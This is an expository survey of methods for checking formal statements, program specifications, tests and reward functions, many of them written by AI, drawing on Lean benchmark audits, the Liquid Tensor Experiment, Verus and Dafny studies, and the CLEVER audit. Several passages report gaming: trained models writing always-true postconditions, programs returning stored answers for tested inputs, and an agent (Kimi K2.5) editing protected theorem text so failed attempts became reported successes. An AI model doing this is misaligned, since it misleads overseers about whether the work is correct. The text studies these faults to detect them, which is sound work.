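Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five Lean benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements that developers use to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. Counting each published version separately, they checked 13 collections with 10,318 problems. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong.

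Neither number is an error rate. Seven of the 13 collections are versions of one benchmark, miniF2F, so the same mistake can count several times. Half of the certified findings (199) are axioms in another benchmark, ProverBench, which has 325 problems. An axiom in a problem file is a serious fault, but it can still be true. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues print an axiom that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, which can be confirmed by multiplying both sides by 1 + a.

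Another 79 findings are counterexamples. The checker finds them by searching small cases, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for one that meets the hypotheses but violates the conclusion, since one such case is enough to disprove the statement.

Most of the remaining findings are warnings about Lean's default values. For each division a/b in a statement, the checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not 0, and it reports the division only if it can't. It checks subtraction, square roots and logarithms in much the same way. The researchers labelled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 (76%) were real problems.

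A problem from FormalMath, the largest of the benchmarks, shows how much damage one subtraction can do. It defines two sets, with a and b running over the positive whole numbers:

```
M = { a² + 1 }          = {2, 5, 10, 17, …}
N = { b² − 4b + 5 }     = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}
```

The correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. For b = 1, 2 and 3, b² − 4b should be negative, but Lean makes it 0, so the formula gives 5 each time. Lean's N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}, which is missing 1 and 2. This makes N a proper subset of M, so the formal theorem is the reverse of the correct answer. Working out the first few members of each set by hand is enough to find the error.

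The audit's clearest vacuous statement came from an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench. The problem concerns an infinite word made of the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N, meaning that it repeats every N letters and no smaller number will do. The Lean version expressed "no smaller number will do" as

```
∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

The hypothesis in CombiBench's Lean statement included the case N' = 0, so it required a word not to have period 0. This is impossible, because shifting a word by 0 letters always leaves it unchanged, so every word has period 0 in Lean. A solver could use the contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines without reasoning about words. Requiring 0 < N' < N fixes this, and CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

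False statements in a benchmark make provers look worse than they are, whereas vacuous or weak ones make them look better. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had certified faults and were unprovable as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the correction, one solved 3 and the other solved 2, so the faults had lowered their scores slightly.

### Cases with known answers

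Vacuity checks test whether a definition has any effect. To find out whether it has the right effect, testers need cases whose answers they already know.

| Test | Example | Kind of mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Something the definition must accept | The word abababab… has minimal period 2 | Too strict, or contradictory |
| Something the definition must reject | 100 is not the largest number in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | Too permissive |
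| A value or theorem that must follow | A known formula gives the right number at a sample point | Depends on the fact |
| Equivalence to a separate definition | Two definitions of a perfect set agree | Any difference between the two |

The test in the first row would have exposed the mistake in CombiBench's definition. Under that definition, abababab… does not have minimal period 2, because 0 also counts as a period and is smaller.

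Different tests catch different mistakes, even within one short definition. Another CombiBench problem takes 997 points in the plane, colours the midpoint of every pair red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. Two extreme arrangements are easy to work out:

- **All 997 points in the same place.** The Lean version allowed this and counted one red point, so the theorem was false. The formalizer had forgotten to require the points to be distinct.
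- **Points at 1, 2, 3, …, 997 on a line.** The midpoints are (i + j)/2 with i < j. The sum i + j takes every value from 3 to 1993, which makes exactly 1,991 red points. The Lean definition gives 1,993, because it also pairs each point with itself and so colours the two end points.

Someone who ran only the first test would have added the missing condition but left a theorem slightly weaker than the original. CombiBench's corrected version fixes both mistakes.

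Numerical checks can reveal errors in a source as well as in its translation. While formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, Mei and Douglas found an entry that equates an infinite sum with an expression containing the function θ₄. At one sample point the sum is about 1.598, but the expression gives 0.397. Replacing θ₄ with θ₂ makes the two sides agree to more than 20 decimal places. The library's committee confirmed this misprint and two others.

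The most demanding test, in the last row of the table, is to prove that a definition is equivalent to another definition of the same concept. When the benchmark ProofNet appeared, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so ProofNet included its own, which requires a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. Mathlib later added its own definition, `Perfect`. In informal mathematics the two are interchangeable, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent before using one for the other. That proof also tests the definitions, because it would fail if one were right and the other wrong.

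Chow (2025) notes in *Mathlib as a source of definitions* that having several definitions of a concept often makes sense if they are provably equivalent, but can lead to subtle errors if they are not. In the same online discussion, the Mathlib contributor Oliver Nash gives perfect fields as a case where Mathlib keeps two related definitions along with the proofs that connect them. Nash explains that Mathlib doesn't do this everywhere because the number of possible theorems grows too quickly. If a theorem has five assumptions and each has two equivalent forms, there are 2⁵ = 32 versions, and users will often find that the one they need is missing. A project can avoid this problem by keeping the second definition in a test file and using only the first in its theorems.

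### The test file of the Liquid Tensor Experiment

The most thorough published example of such tests comes from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project in which about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists used Lean to check a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. They finished in July 2022. The theorem's conclusion is that certain groups are all zero:

```
Extⁱ(M, V) = 0   for every i ≥ 1
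```

Here M is a space of measures and V is a p-Banach space, a kind of complete vector space. The theorem's conclusion is easy to fake, because anyone who defined Ext to be zero could prove it in one line. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* says the team joked about having done this by accident, and then had to work out how to convince people they had not.

The theorem depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib, so checking by reading alone would have been slow. The team instead wrote a folder of examples that people with little experience of Lean could follow. The folder contains three main tests for Ext.

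**Ext⁰ is Hom.** In degree 0, Ext(X, Y) should be Hom(X, Y), the group of structure-preserving maps from X to Y. The folder contains a proof that it is. This rules out a definition that is zero in every degree, but not one that is correct in degree 0 and zero above it. The second definition could be used to fake the theorem just as well, because the theorem only covers degrees 1 and up.

**Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n.** This is a standard first exercise. Ext¹(X, Y) describes the ways to build a larger commutative group that contains Y and becomes X when Y is divided out. When X and Y are both ℤ/2, the larger group can be the pairs of bits or the whole numbers modulo 4, so Ext¹ has two elements and is not zero. The test needs n greater than 1, because for n = 1 all the groups are trivial and a definition that always gave zero would pass.

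**Ext has the right universal property.** A definition could still be correct in degrees 0 and 1 but give zero in every higher degree. To exclude this, the team proved that Ext is a "universal δ-functor". Roughly, this means that the groups in all degrees fit together in long exact sequences, which are chains of maps where each map sends to zero exactly what the previous one produces. It also means that any map from Hom to the degree 0 part of another family with such sequences extends in exactly one way to compatible maps from Ext in all degrees. By a standard argument, only one family of groups can have this property, apart from relabelling.

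| Candidate for Ext | Ext⁰ is Hom | Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is ℤ/n for n ≥ 2 | Universal property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every degree | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hom in degree 0, zero above | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Correct in degrees 0 and 1, zero above | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Correct in every degree | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The universal property would be enough if everyone trusted its statement, but that statement depends on δ-functors, which the team had to define because Mathlib lacked them. Someone must therefore read that new definition as well. The exercise with ℤ/n rules out fewer wrong definitions, but a reader can understand it in a minute.

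The folder tests the other ingredients in different ways. For the real numbers, it has proofs that Lean's version is an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and that there is exactly one isomorphism between Lean's version and any other such field. Together, these proofs rule out a wrong definition. For p-Banach spaces, it includes a standard example, the sequences of real numbers for which the sum of |aᵢ|ᵖ is finite, which proves that some space satisfies the theorem's hypothesis about V.

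The theorem defines its measures by a construction from finite sets. The folder also contains a second definition, closer to a textbook's, and a proof that the two agree. The same team wrote both definitions, so both could contain the same misunderstanding, but a mistake in the details of only one would probably have made the proof fail.

Commelin and Topaz, who led the project, call the reasoning behind these tests abductive in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023), meaning that if a definition behaves like Ext in every case people try, the simplest explanation is that it is Ext. They do not claim that the tests prove the definitions right. They think subtle mistakes in definitions are rare when an honest mathematician writes the proof, because the mathematician has a mental picture of the objects and would notice odd behaviour. There is less assurance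 of this with an AI system that was rewarded in training for finishing proofs, so the written tests matter more.

### Writing the tests before the definition

The team completed its examples folder after the proof, but some of the properties in it had guided the work from early on. Commelin and Topaz call their method spec-driven development. Someone picks a target such as Ext and enters it in Lean with `sorry` where the definition should go:

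```
def Ext … (n : ℕ) : Aᵒᵖ ⥤ A ⥤ Ab := sorry
```

The next step is to state the properties the finished definition must have, again with `sorry` in place of each proof. For Ext, these included the link to Hom in degree 0 and the long exact sequences. Other members of the team could use the properties straight away, but they could not rely on the details of the definition, because it had none yet. Later, someone supplied the definition and proved the properties, splitting either into smaller targets where necessary.

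Commelin and Topaz recommend the method mainly because it lets specialists work on separate parts of a large proof. It also produces better tests, because people state the properties before the definition exists and so cannot tailor them to it. A person who writes tests for an existing definition can easily choose cases that it happens to get right, and an AI system asked to write both the definition and the tests may do the same.

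They also keep working when the definition changes. The project began with a definition of Ext for single objects, but the team replaced it when they needed one for complexes, which are sequences of objects linked by maps. Proofs that relied only on the stated properties still compiled, and Lean reported errors in those that depended on the old details.

The list of properties has to be strong enough to exclude wrong definitions. In the project's early specification, the degree-0 property alone would have allowed an Ext that was zero in every higher degree, and only the long exact sequences ruled this out.

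### What a finished proof adds

As Buzzard points out in the Xena post, the proof itself is still the strongest evidence that the AI-written definitions of the finite simple groups are correct. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong such evidence is.

Suppose that, before anyone attempts a proof, the definitions have a 70% chance of being right. They have a 25% chance of being wrong in a way that makes the theorem false, so that no proof exists, and a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that makes it trivial, so that a proof certainly exists. Suppose also that if the definitions are right, the system has a 90% chance of proving the theorem, because it can follow a proof mathematicians already have.

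| Definitions | Chance before | Chance of a proof | Product | Chance after a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Wrong, theorem false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, theorem trivial | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.68, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The proof raises the chance that the definitions are right from 70% to about 93%, so on these numbers Buzzard's point holds. The remaining 7% is the chance that the definitions make the theorem trivial, up from 5% before the proof.

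The result depends heavily on how hard the theorem is. For an open problem, the system might have only a 5% chance of finding a proof if the definitions are correct. The first product is then 0.035, and a proof *lowers* the chance that the definitions are right from 70% to 41%. With these starting odds, a proof counts in favour of the definitions only if the system had more than a one-in-six chance of proving the correct theorem. A surprisingly easy proof of a famous conjecture is therefore a reason to recheck the definitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a case in which the AI system Aristotle solved a problem from the Erdős collection because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

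The table also leaves out the possibility that wrong definitions produce a theorem that is true, difficult and different from the intended one. If that case accounts for 10 of the 25 percentage points in the second row, with the same 90% chance of a proof, then after a proof the chance that the definitions are right is 82% instead of 93%.

Known facts are most useful against the doubts that remain after a proof. If correct definitions always pass a set of tests and trivializing ones pass one time in five, the last product in the original table falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the chance that the definitions are right rises to 0.63/0.64, or about 98%. For the finite simple groups, tests could include the sizes of the sporadic groups, the smallest of which, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements.

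A much stronger test would be to prove the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple. Together with the classification, this would show that the list contains exactly the finite simple groups, provided that "finite" and "simple" have their usual meanings in Mathlib. If the entry for one sporadic group defined some other group, the classification would be false unless the intended group appeared elsewhere on the list, so at worst some groups would have the wrong names.

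Even then, someone has to read the definitions, because a list defined as "all finite simple groups" would pass both tests. The classification would then mean only that every finite simple group is a finite simple group. The real theorem is valuable because its list describes the groups explicitly. A reader would need to confirm that each entry constructs its groups without using the property the theorem is about, which should take much less time than confirming that each entry constructs the right groups.

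## Checking program specifications and tests that an AI wrote

Program specifications are easier to test than most mathematical definitions, because someone who wants a program can usually give an example input and the correct output. But a specification covers every possible input, and one that looks right on a few examples can still accept useless programs.

### Preconditions, postconditions and two kinds of error

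A program p meets a specification if its output satisfies the postcondition for every input that the precondition allows:

```
for every input x:  Pre(x) → Post(x, p(x))
```

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, and this requirement must also be written carefully. The table shows which possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3 satisfy each of four versions of the postcondition.

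| Postcondition | Empty list | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| In order, same length as the input | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| In order, same length, same values ignoring repeats | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

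A postcondition can also reject correct outputs. If "in order" means that each number must be larger than the one before it, the sorted list 1, 3, 3 fails because 3 repeats.

Preconditions can go wrong in both directions too, but with the opposite effects:

| | Accepts too much | Accepts too little |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | A wrong program can pass | A right program can fail |
| Precondition | A right program can fail, because it must also handle inputs it was never meant for | A wrong program can pass, because the proof ignores some inputs that users will supply |

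*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a precondition that accepts too few inputs. The program is supposed to search a sorted list, but the precondition requires each number to be larger than the last, which excludes valid lists with repeated numbers, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A program could meet that specification and still crash on this list. In the extreme case, the precondition is `false`, which excludes every input, so every program passes.

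### When "not both even" replaced "no common factor"

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI agents could turn programming problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. Their 581 problems come from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. One problem asks for a way to split a given range of whole numbers into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1.

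In one task, a program had to split a range of whole numbers into pairs, with no factor greater than 1 shared within a pair. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even. Every correct answer meets this condition, but so do some wrong ones. For the range 3 to 6, the postcondition accepted the correct answer (3, 4) and (5, 6), but it also accepted (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

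A programmer might never notice the mistake in the specification, because verifying the simplest correct program would not reveal it. That program pairs each number with its neighbour, which works because consecutive numbers have no common factor, and it would meet the faulty specification as well as the correct one.

In another task, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a function that compares two rectangles by this value but never used it in the postcondition. The specification therefore accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle, with a value of about 17.1, when the sticks could also form a 1 by 1 square, with a value of 16. A reviewer who skimmed the file could easily see the comparison function and assume that the specification enforced the requirement.

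### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Agarwal and colleagues looked for such mistakes without an expert-written reference by running each specification on known cases. Verus specifications are logical formulas that can't normally run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles them into ordinary code. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

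Many of the wrong outputs came from Codeforces "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input designed to break someone else's program that has already passed the official tests. If the hack works, the program's output is a realistic wrong answer. On average, each problem had 55 wrong outputs, 21 invalid inputs, about 80 valid inputs and about 80 correct outputs.

| Model | Specifications that accepted everything they should | Specifications that also rejected everything they should |
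|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the columns differ by about 109 specifications. These passed every test on valid inputs and correct outputs but also accepted at least one invalid input or incorrect output, so a test suite made only of correct examples would have missed them all.

Some failures were less dangerous because the specification didn't compile. Of the 527 GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that did compile, 191 (36%) failed at least one test. Misunderstanding the problem explains only some of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single correct output for each input and for which the model had written a faulty specification. The model wrote a Python program that passed the tests for 153 of these problems.

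GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent. In three attempts at each problem, it wrote a correct specification at least once for 75.6% of the problems, but all three times for only 34.8%. When attempts disagree, at least one must be wrong, so comparing a few specifications for the same problem is an easy way to find problems that need attention.

Training can make weak specifications more common. In *Re:Form*, Yan and colleagues trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. They compared the results with reference specifications by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting how many were at least as strong. Here are the figures for their largest model, with 14 billion parameters:

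| Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Then rewarded for compiling and verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Then also rewarded for matching or exceeding the reference | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the reward for verifying, the share of specifications that verified rose by almost 30 percentage points, but the share at least as strong as the reference rose by only 3. The trained models sometimes wrote postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"`, which are always true. Other weak specifications looked more sensible. For example, one program searches a grid for a princess, marked p, and returns her position. The reference specification required the returned square to contain a p. The specification written by the model rewarded for verifying required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the size of the grid, which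 most wrong answers satisfy.

The additional reward in the last row depends on two proofs:

```
Pre_ref → Pre_new
Pre_ref → (Post_new → Post_ref)
```

The AI-written specification must cover every input that the reference specification covers, and any output it accepts on those inputs must also satisfy the reference. Proving this is not enough, because a postcondition of `false` accepts no outputs and would pass. The program must also meet the AI-written specification, and no program can return an output that satisfies `false`.

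These figures don't measure how many specifications were right, because an AI also wrote the reference, the verifier sometimes fails to prove a true relationship, and both specifications describe an existing program, including any bugs. The comparison between the rows is better evidence, because the same limits apply to each row.

### The CLEVER audit

Specifications written by people can be just as bad. CLEVER, a 2025 Lean benchmark, has 161 short programming tasks, each with a human-written reference specification. An AI system must write its own specification from the task description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed both stages for more than one task.

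Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran the benchmark again with three agent systems, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent could report an error in either one, or report that both were fair readings of the description. The researchers asked for an argument or counterexample in support. They combined the results of Claude's runs into one verdict per task and inspected them:

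| Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference specification is faulty | 80 |
| The reference relies on a faulty helper function | 1 |
| Claude proved a specification equivalent to a sound reference | 65 |
| The reference is sound, but Claude's specifications followed other fair readings | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid specification | 2 |

Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted all of them. The other two systems, whose reports did not affect the verdicts, together found 77 of the 81 faults. They also reported faults in 8 of the 80 sound tasks, and 5 of those 8 were among the 13 with several fair readings.

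Of the 80 faulty references, 48 expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. Fifteen used "and" where they needed "if". Suppose a square root function should work for numbers that are at least 0. "If x ≥ 0, then the result squared is x" requires nothing for negative x, but "x ≥ 0 and the result squared is x" is false for every negative x, whatever the program returns. Twelve others had missing brackets. Lean treats `A ∧ B → C` as "if A and B, then C". Without brackets, "the output has the right length, and if i is a valid position, then item i is correct" therefore becomes "if the output has the right length and i is a valid position, then item i is correct", which any output of the wrong length satisfies.

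Another 21 references were based on a misreading of the description or used the wrong operation. Separately, four tasks were impossible, or at least beyond current mathematics, because of parts the systems could not change. In one of them, proving the program correct would essentially have required proving the Collatz conjecture.

When writing programs, Claude reported a faulty specification for only 44 of the 81 tasks. For 34 others, it wrote a program and proved that the program met the faulty specification. These proofs were more common when the fault made the specification weaker (13 of 17 tasks) than for other faults (21 of 64). An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 tasks. Comparing each reference specification with a second one written independently from the same description found far more.

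By the benchmark's rules, Claude completed at most 59 of the 161 tasks. It completed 151 of 157 (96.2%) when the four impossible tasks were excluded and it proved its programs against its own specifications. The second figure relies partly on Claude's judgement that its specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected those judgements. The number of faulty references could also be higher than 80, because an agent whose specification repeats the reference's mistake can prove the two equivalent. This happened three times in the other systems' runs, and the audit caught those cases only because other runs had found the fault.

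### When equivalent specifications are both wrong

CLEVER counts two specifications, P and Q, as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them:

```
for every program f:  (for every x, P(f, x)) ↔ (for every x, Q(f, x))
```

If no program can meet P and no program can meet Q, both sides are false for every f and the theorem holds. For example, let P and Q both require a sorted list that contains each value as often as the input does. Let P also require that no number repeats, and let Q also require that the list is longer than the input. No program can meet P on the input 3, 1, 3, and no program can meet Q on any input. P and Q are therefore "equivalent" although their requirements differ. Claude proved two theorems of this kind during the audit.

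Sosso and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to compare the specifications input by input. This separates P from Q because, for the input 2, 1, P accepts the output 1, 2 and Q accepts no output. The other is to require a program that provably meets each specification. This is safer because two specifications can agree on every input and still both reject every output for some input.

A failed equivalence proof can be misleading too. One CLEVER task requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is allowed, so two careful people could write different specifications without either being wrong. For reasons like this, none of Claude's specifications matched the reference on 13 tasks where the reference was sound.

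Listing more readings hardly helped. The researchers asked Claude to write every admissible specification for 105 tasks where it had not matched the reference in its previous run. It produced 290 specifications, but only 15 of them, for 11 tasks, were equivalent to the reference. The most common disagreements were about unusual inputs, such as negative numbers or empty lists. When this kind of mismatch appears, it is best to ask whoever requested the program what they wanted, since no proof can settle that.

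### Trying to break a specification

Most new programs have no reference specification, so people have to test the AI's specification directly. The simplest test is to run it on inputs and outputs with known answers, including wrong outputs. This may not take many cases. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated what smaller test suites would have found, most of the drop in the models' scores came within the first 25 to 50 cases of each kind.

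Another test is to look for a bad program that meets the specification. Amster and colleagues describe such a step in AlphaVerus, a system that writes verified code. A model tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program. For sorting, the obvious attempts are returning the empty list, returning the input unchanged and returning a constant. If any of these passes verification, the specification is too weak. This test needs no reference and produces a concrete example that even someone who can't read the specification can understand.

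Impossible specifications need the opposite test, which is to look for a valid input with no acceptable output:

```
there is an x such that  Pre(x)  and, for every y, not Post(x, y)
```

For the sorting specification that forbids repeats, x = 3, 1, 3 is such an input, because every list with the same elements contains two 3s. Proving this shows that no program can meet the specification. If the prover finds no such input, the specification may still be impossible to meet, but a program that provably meets it would rule that out. An AI system can therefore search for the program and the impossibility proof at the same time. For some specifications, such as the CLEVER task that depends on the Collatz conjecture, the search will find neither.

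These tests find different faults. Returning the empty list exposes the weak sorting specification, which can't be proved impossible because some programs meet it. Trying bad programs would never expose the fault in the version that forbids repeats, because no program meets that version.

### Asking a model to compare the specification with the request

Judge models can review specifications that nobody has the time or knowledge to test. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge the 527 specifications it had written that compiled. It approved 359, of which 49 (14%) had failed at least one test, and rejected 26 that had passed every test. When the same model writes and judges a specification, it may be especially likely to repeat its own misunderstanding as a judge.

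Amster and colleagues tested whether back-translation works better. In their tool, claimcheck, the judge sees only the request and an English description of the specification. One faulty Dafny specification was meant to remove the first element of a list but removed the last instead. The English description mentioned the last element, so the judge could see the conflict without reading any code.

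The Dafny tests used 182 faulty pairs of requests and specifications, in which earlier researchers had planted a mistake in either the request or the specification. Dafny verified all 182. The tests also used 180 faithful pairs, many of them rewritten without a change of meaning so that a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits. The table compares claimcheck with a single judge that saw both the request and the specification and had the same list of harmless rewrites.

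| Language and method | Faulty pairs caught | Faithful pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single judge | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Lean, single judge | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 88.4% | 87.4% |

On Dafny, claimcheck did better in both columns. On Lean, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed 11.6% of the faulty statements, compared with 4.1% for the single judge. Someone mainly worried about missing a bad specification might prefer the single judge for Lean, or use both methods and investigate whatever either one flags.

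The benefit also depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge and could also see the specification, back-translation scored within a point of a single judge with the same list of rewrites. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on AI-written Lean statements, in which back-translation did clearly worse than a direct judge. Because the mistakes in their own benchmark were planted, the percentages can't be used to predict how many mistakes either method would miss in new AI-written specifications.

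### What gets past several checks

*AuXSpec* describes a system that puts each specification through several checks in a row. The specification has to compile, give the right answers on test cases fixed in advance, and satisfy judge models. It has two versions of its postcondition: a logical description of a correct output, for use in proofs, and a version that Lean can run.

An AI pipeline produced 3,037 specifications that passed these checks. The researchers then looked for remaining errors in three ways:

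| Further check | Specifications checked | Specifications with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that the two versions of the postcondition agree | 3,037 | 31 |
| Expert review against the problem description | 300 | 21 |
| Proving that a program meets the specification | The same 300 | 1 more |

Most of the errors in the first row (19 of 31) were in the logical version, which the tests never run. Whenever tests run only an executable copy of a specification, they can pass while the version used in the proof is wrong, unless someone proves that the two agree.

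Experts found errors in 7% of the specifications they reviewed. In nine cases, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agreed could not have revealed it. The judge models were of limited use after the tests. They rejected between 1.7% and 3.8% of the specification parts that had passed, and missed every error that the experts or the proofs found later.

The researchers also trained two models to write specifications, using these checks as the reward. They then reviewed 100 of the trained models' specifications that had passed all the checks (compiling, testing and judging). Ten were wrong, all in the precondition, which defines the valid inputs. A person who has time to read only part of a specification from such a system should probably start with the precondition.

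### Mutation score and the tests that agents write

Coding agents often write tests for their own programs. Even when a program passes them, the tests may have the same weakness as a verified specification and accept almost any program. Mutation testing measures this weakness by making small changes to the program, one at a time, and rerunning the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test, excluding mutants that behave just like the original.

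Suppose an agent writes this function to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list a:

```
def first(a, k):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        if a[i] == k:
            return i
    return -1
```

It also writes three tests on the list 10, 20, 30. Searching for 20 should give 1 (positions start at 0), searching for 10 should give 0, and searching for 40 should give −1, which means "not found". The tests run every line of the function, so a coverage tool would report 100%, but the mutation score is much lower.

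| Change to the program | Do the three tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Skip the first element | Yes |
| Replace `==` with `!=` | Yes |
| Return 0 when k is missing | Yes |
| Skip the last element | No |
| Replace `==` with `>=` | No |
| Search from the end of the list | No |
| Stop as soon as an element is larger than k | No, but the result is the same for every sorted list |

The last mutant doesn't count, because no test on a sorted list could catch it. The tests catch three of the other six, so the score is 50%. The three they miss show which tests to add. On the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, searching for 30 should return 4, searching for 24 should return −1, and searching for 20 should return 1. Each of these tests catches one of the remaining mutants, and together they raise the score to 100%.

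Mutants that behave the same as the original program are a practical problem because someone has to identify them and exclude them from the score. If a tool generates 200 mutants, the tests catch 150, and 30 of the 50 survivors are equivalent to the original, the score is 150/170, or 88%. If the equivalent mutants were counted, the score would be 75%, and an agent told to improve it would waste effort trying to catch mutants that no test can catch.

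Specifications can be scored similarly, using wrong outputs instead of altered programs. In the sorting table, the postcondition "in order" rejects none of the three wrong outputs, so it scores 0%. The later versions reject one, two and all three, so they score 33%, 67% and 100%. The test must also include correct outputs, because a postcondition of `false` rejects every output and would also score 100%.

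A high mutation score shows that the tests detect changes in the program, but it doesn't show that the program is right. Suppose the agent misread the request and wrote a program that returns the *last* position of k. It would probably write tests that expect 3 for the search for 20, and these could catch every mutant of the wrong program. The score would be 100%, although both the program and the tests were wrong. The expected answers need to come from a separate source, such as examples from the person who made the request.

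In *AuXSpec*, the expected answers in the fixed test cases came from existing solutions, and a model wrote the commands that ran the tests in Lean. During repairs, the system attributed 113 failures to test cases. A model traced 55 of these to the AI-written commands and 52 to the AI-written plan for the specification, but none to the fixed test cases. The diagnosis came from a model rather than an expert, but it suggests that errors in the AI-written commands were a larger problem here than errors in the original answers.

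AI-written tests may also miss the hardest bugs. Agarwal and colleagues used hacks written by people partly because language models in earlier research struggled to find inputs that break almost-correct programs.

Programs can also pass good tests without solving the task properly. Judge models in the *AuXSpec* pipeline rejected 717 of 3,667 programs that had passed every test. Many were too slow for large inputs or had a fixed limit on the number of steps, which could hide a failure to finish. Fifteen returned stored answers for the tested inputs. Running such a program on new inputs would expose it, but mutation testing might not, because changing any stored answer would make a test fail.

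An agent that can edit the tests or the specification can pass even more easily by changing them. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote the specification, and some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then had their software compare the protected text with the original after each attempt, restore anything that had changed and tell the agent to continue.

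## Checking reward functions and training tasks that an AI wrote

Unlike a verifier, which examines a program that already exists, a reward function helps to produce the behaviour it scores. Training can therefore lead an agent to rely mainly on a loophole that nobody would hit by accident.

### How a language model writes and revises a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. Their system works in a loop:

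1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A fresh agent trains on each one.
3. A fitness function, F, scores each trained agent.
4. The system lists how F and each part of the best reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the list and writes 16 revised versions of that reward.

Ma and colleagues ran the five-round loop five times for each task. Across 29 tasks, the resulting rewards beat expert-written rewards 83% of the time.

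The people who built the benchmarks had written F, so they determined what counted as doing each task, and GPT-4 determined only how to teach it. For the 20 tasks with a pair of robot hands, F recorded only whether the robot succeeded. That is a good way to rank finished agents, but it gives an agent that has just started training almost nothing to learn from.

One of the printed rewards shows why this division matters. It subtracts a term named `angular_velocity_penalty`, which for a spin speed ω above 0.5 is

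```
exp(−5(ω − 0.5))
```

The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so the agent loses less reward for spinning fast than for spinning slowly, the opposite of what the penalty's name suggests. This may not matter if F is available, because F scores the trained agent, and an agent that learned bad habits from its reward will score lower than one trained on a better reward. Without F, somebody has to notice the mistake in the code.

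### What replaces the outside score

Some recent work still checks AI-written rewards against an outside score. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), for example, ranks them by how well a simulated network performs. But such a score can be as hard to write as the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) points out that success may be too vague or complex to put into numbers, and that expert judgements may cost too much to collect during training.

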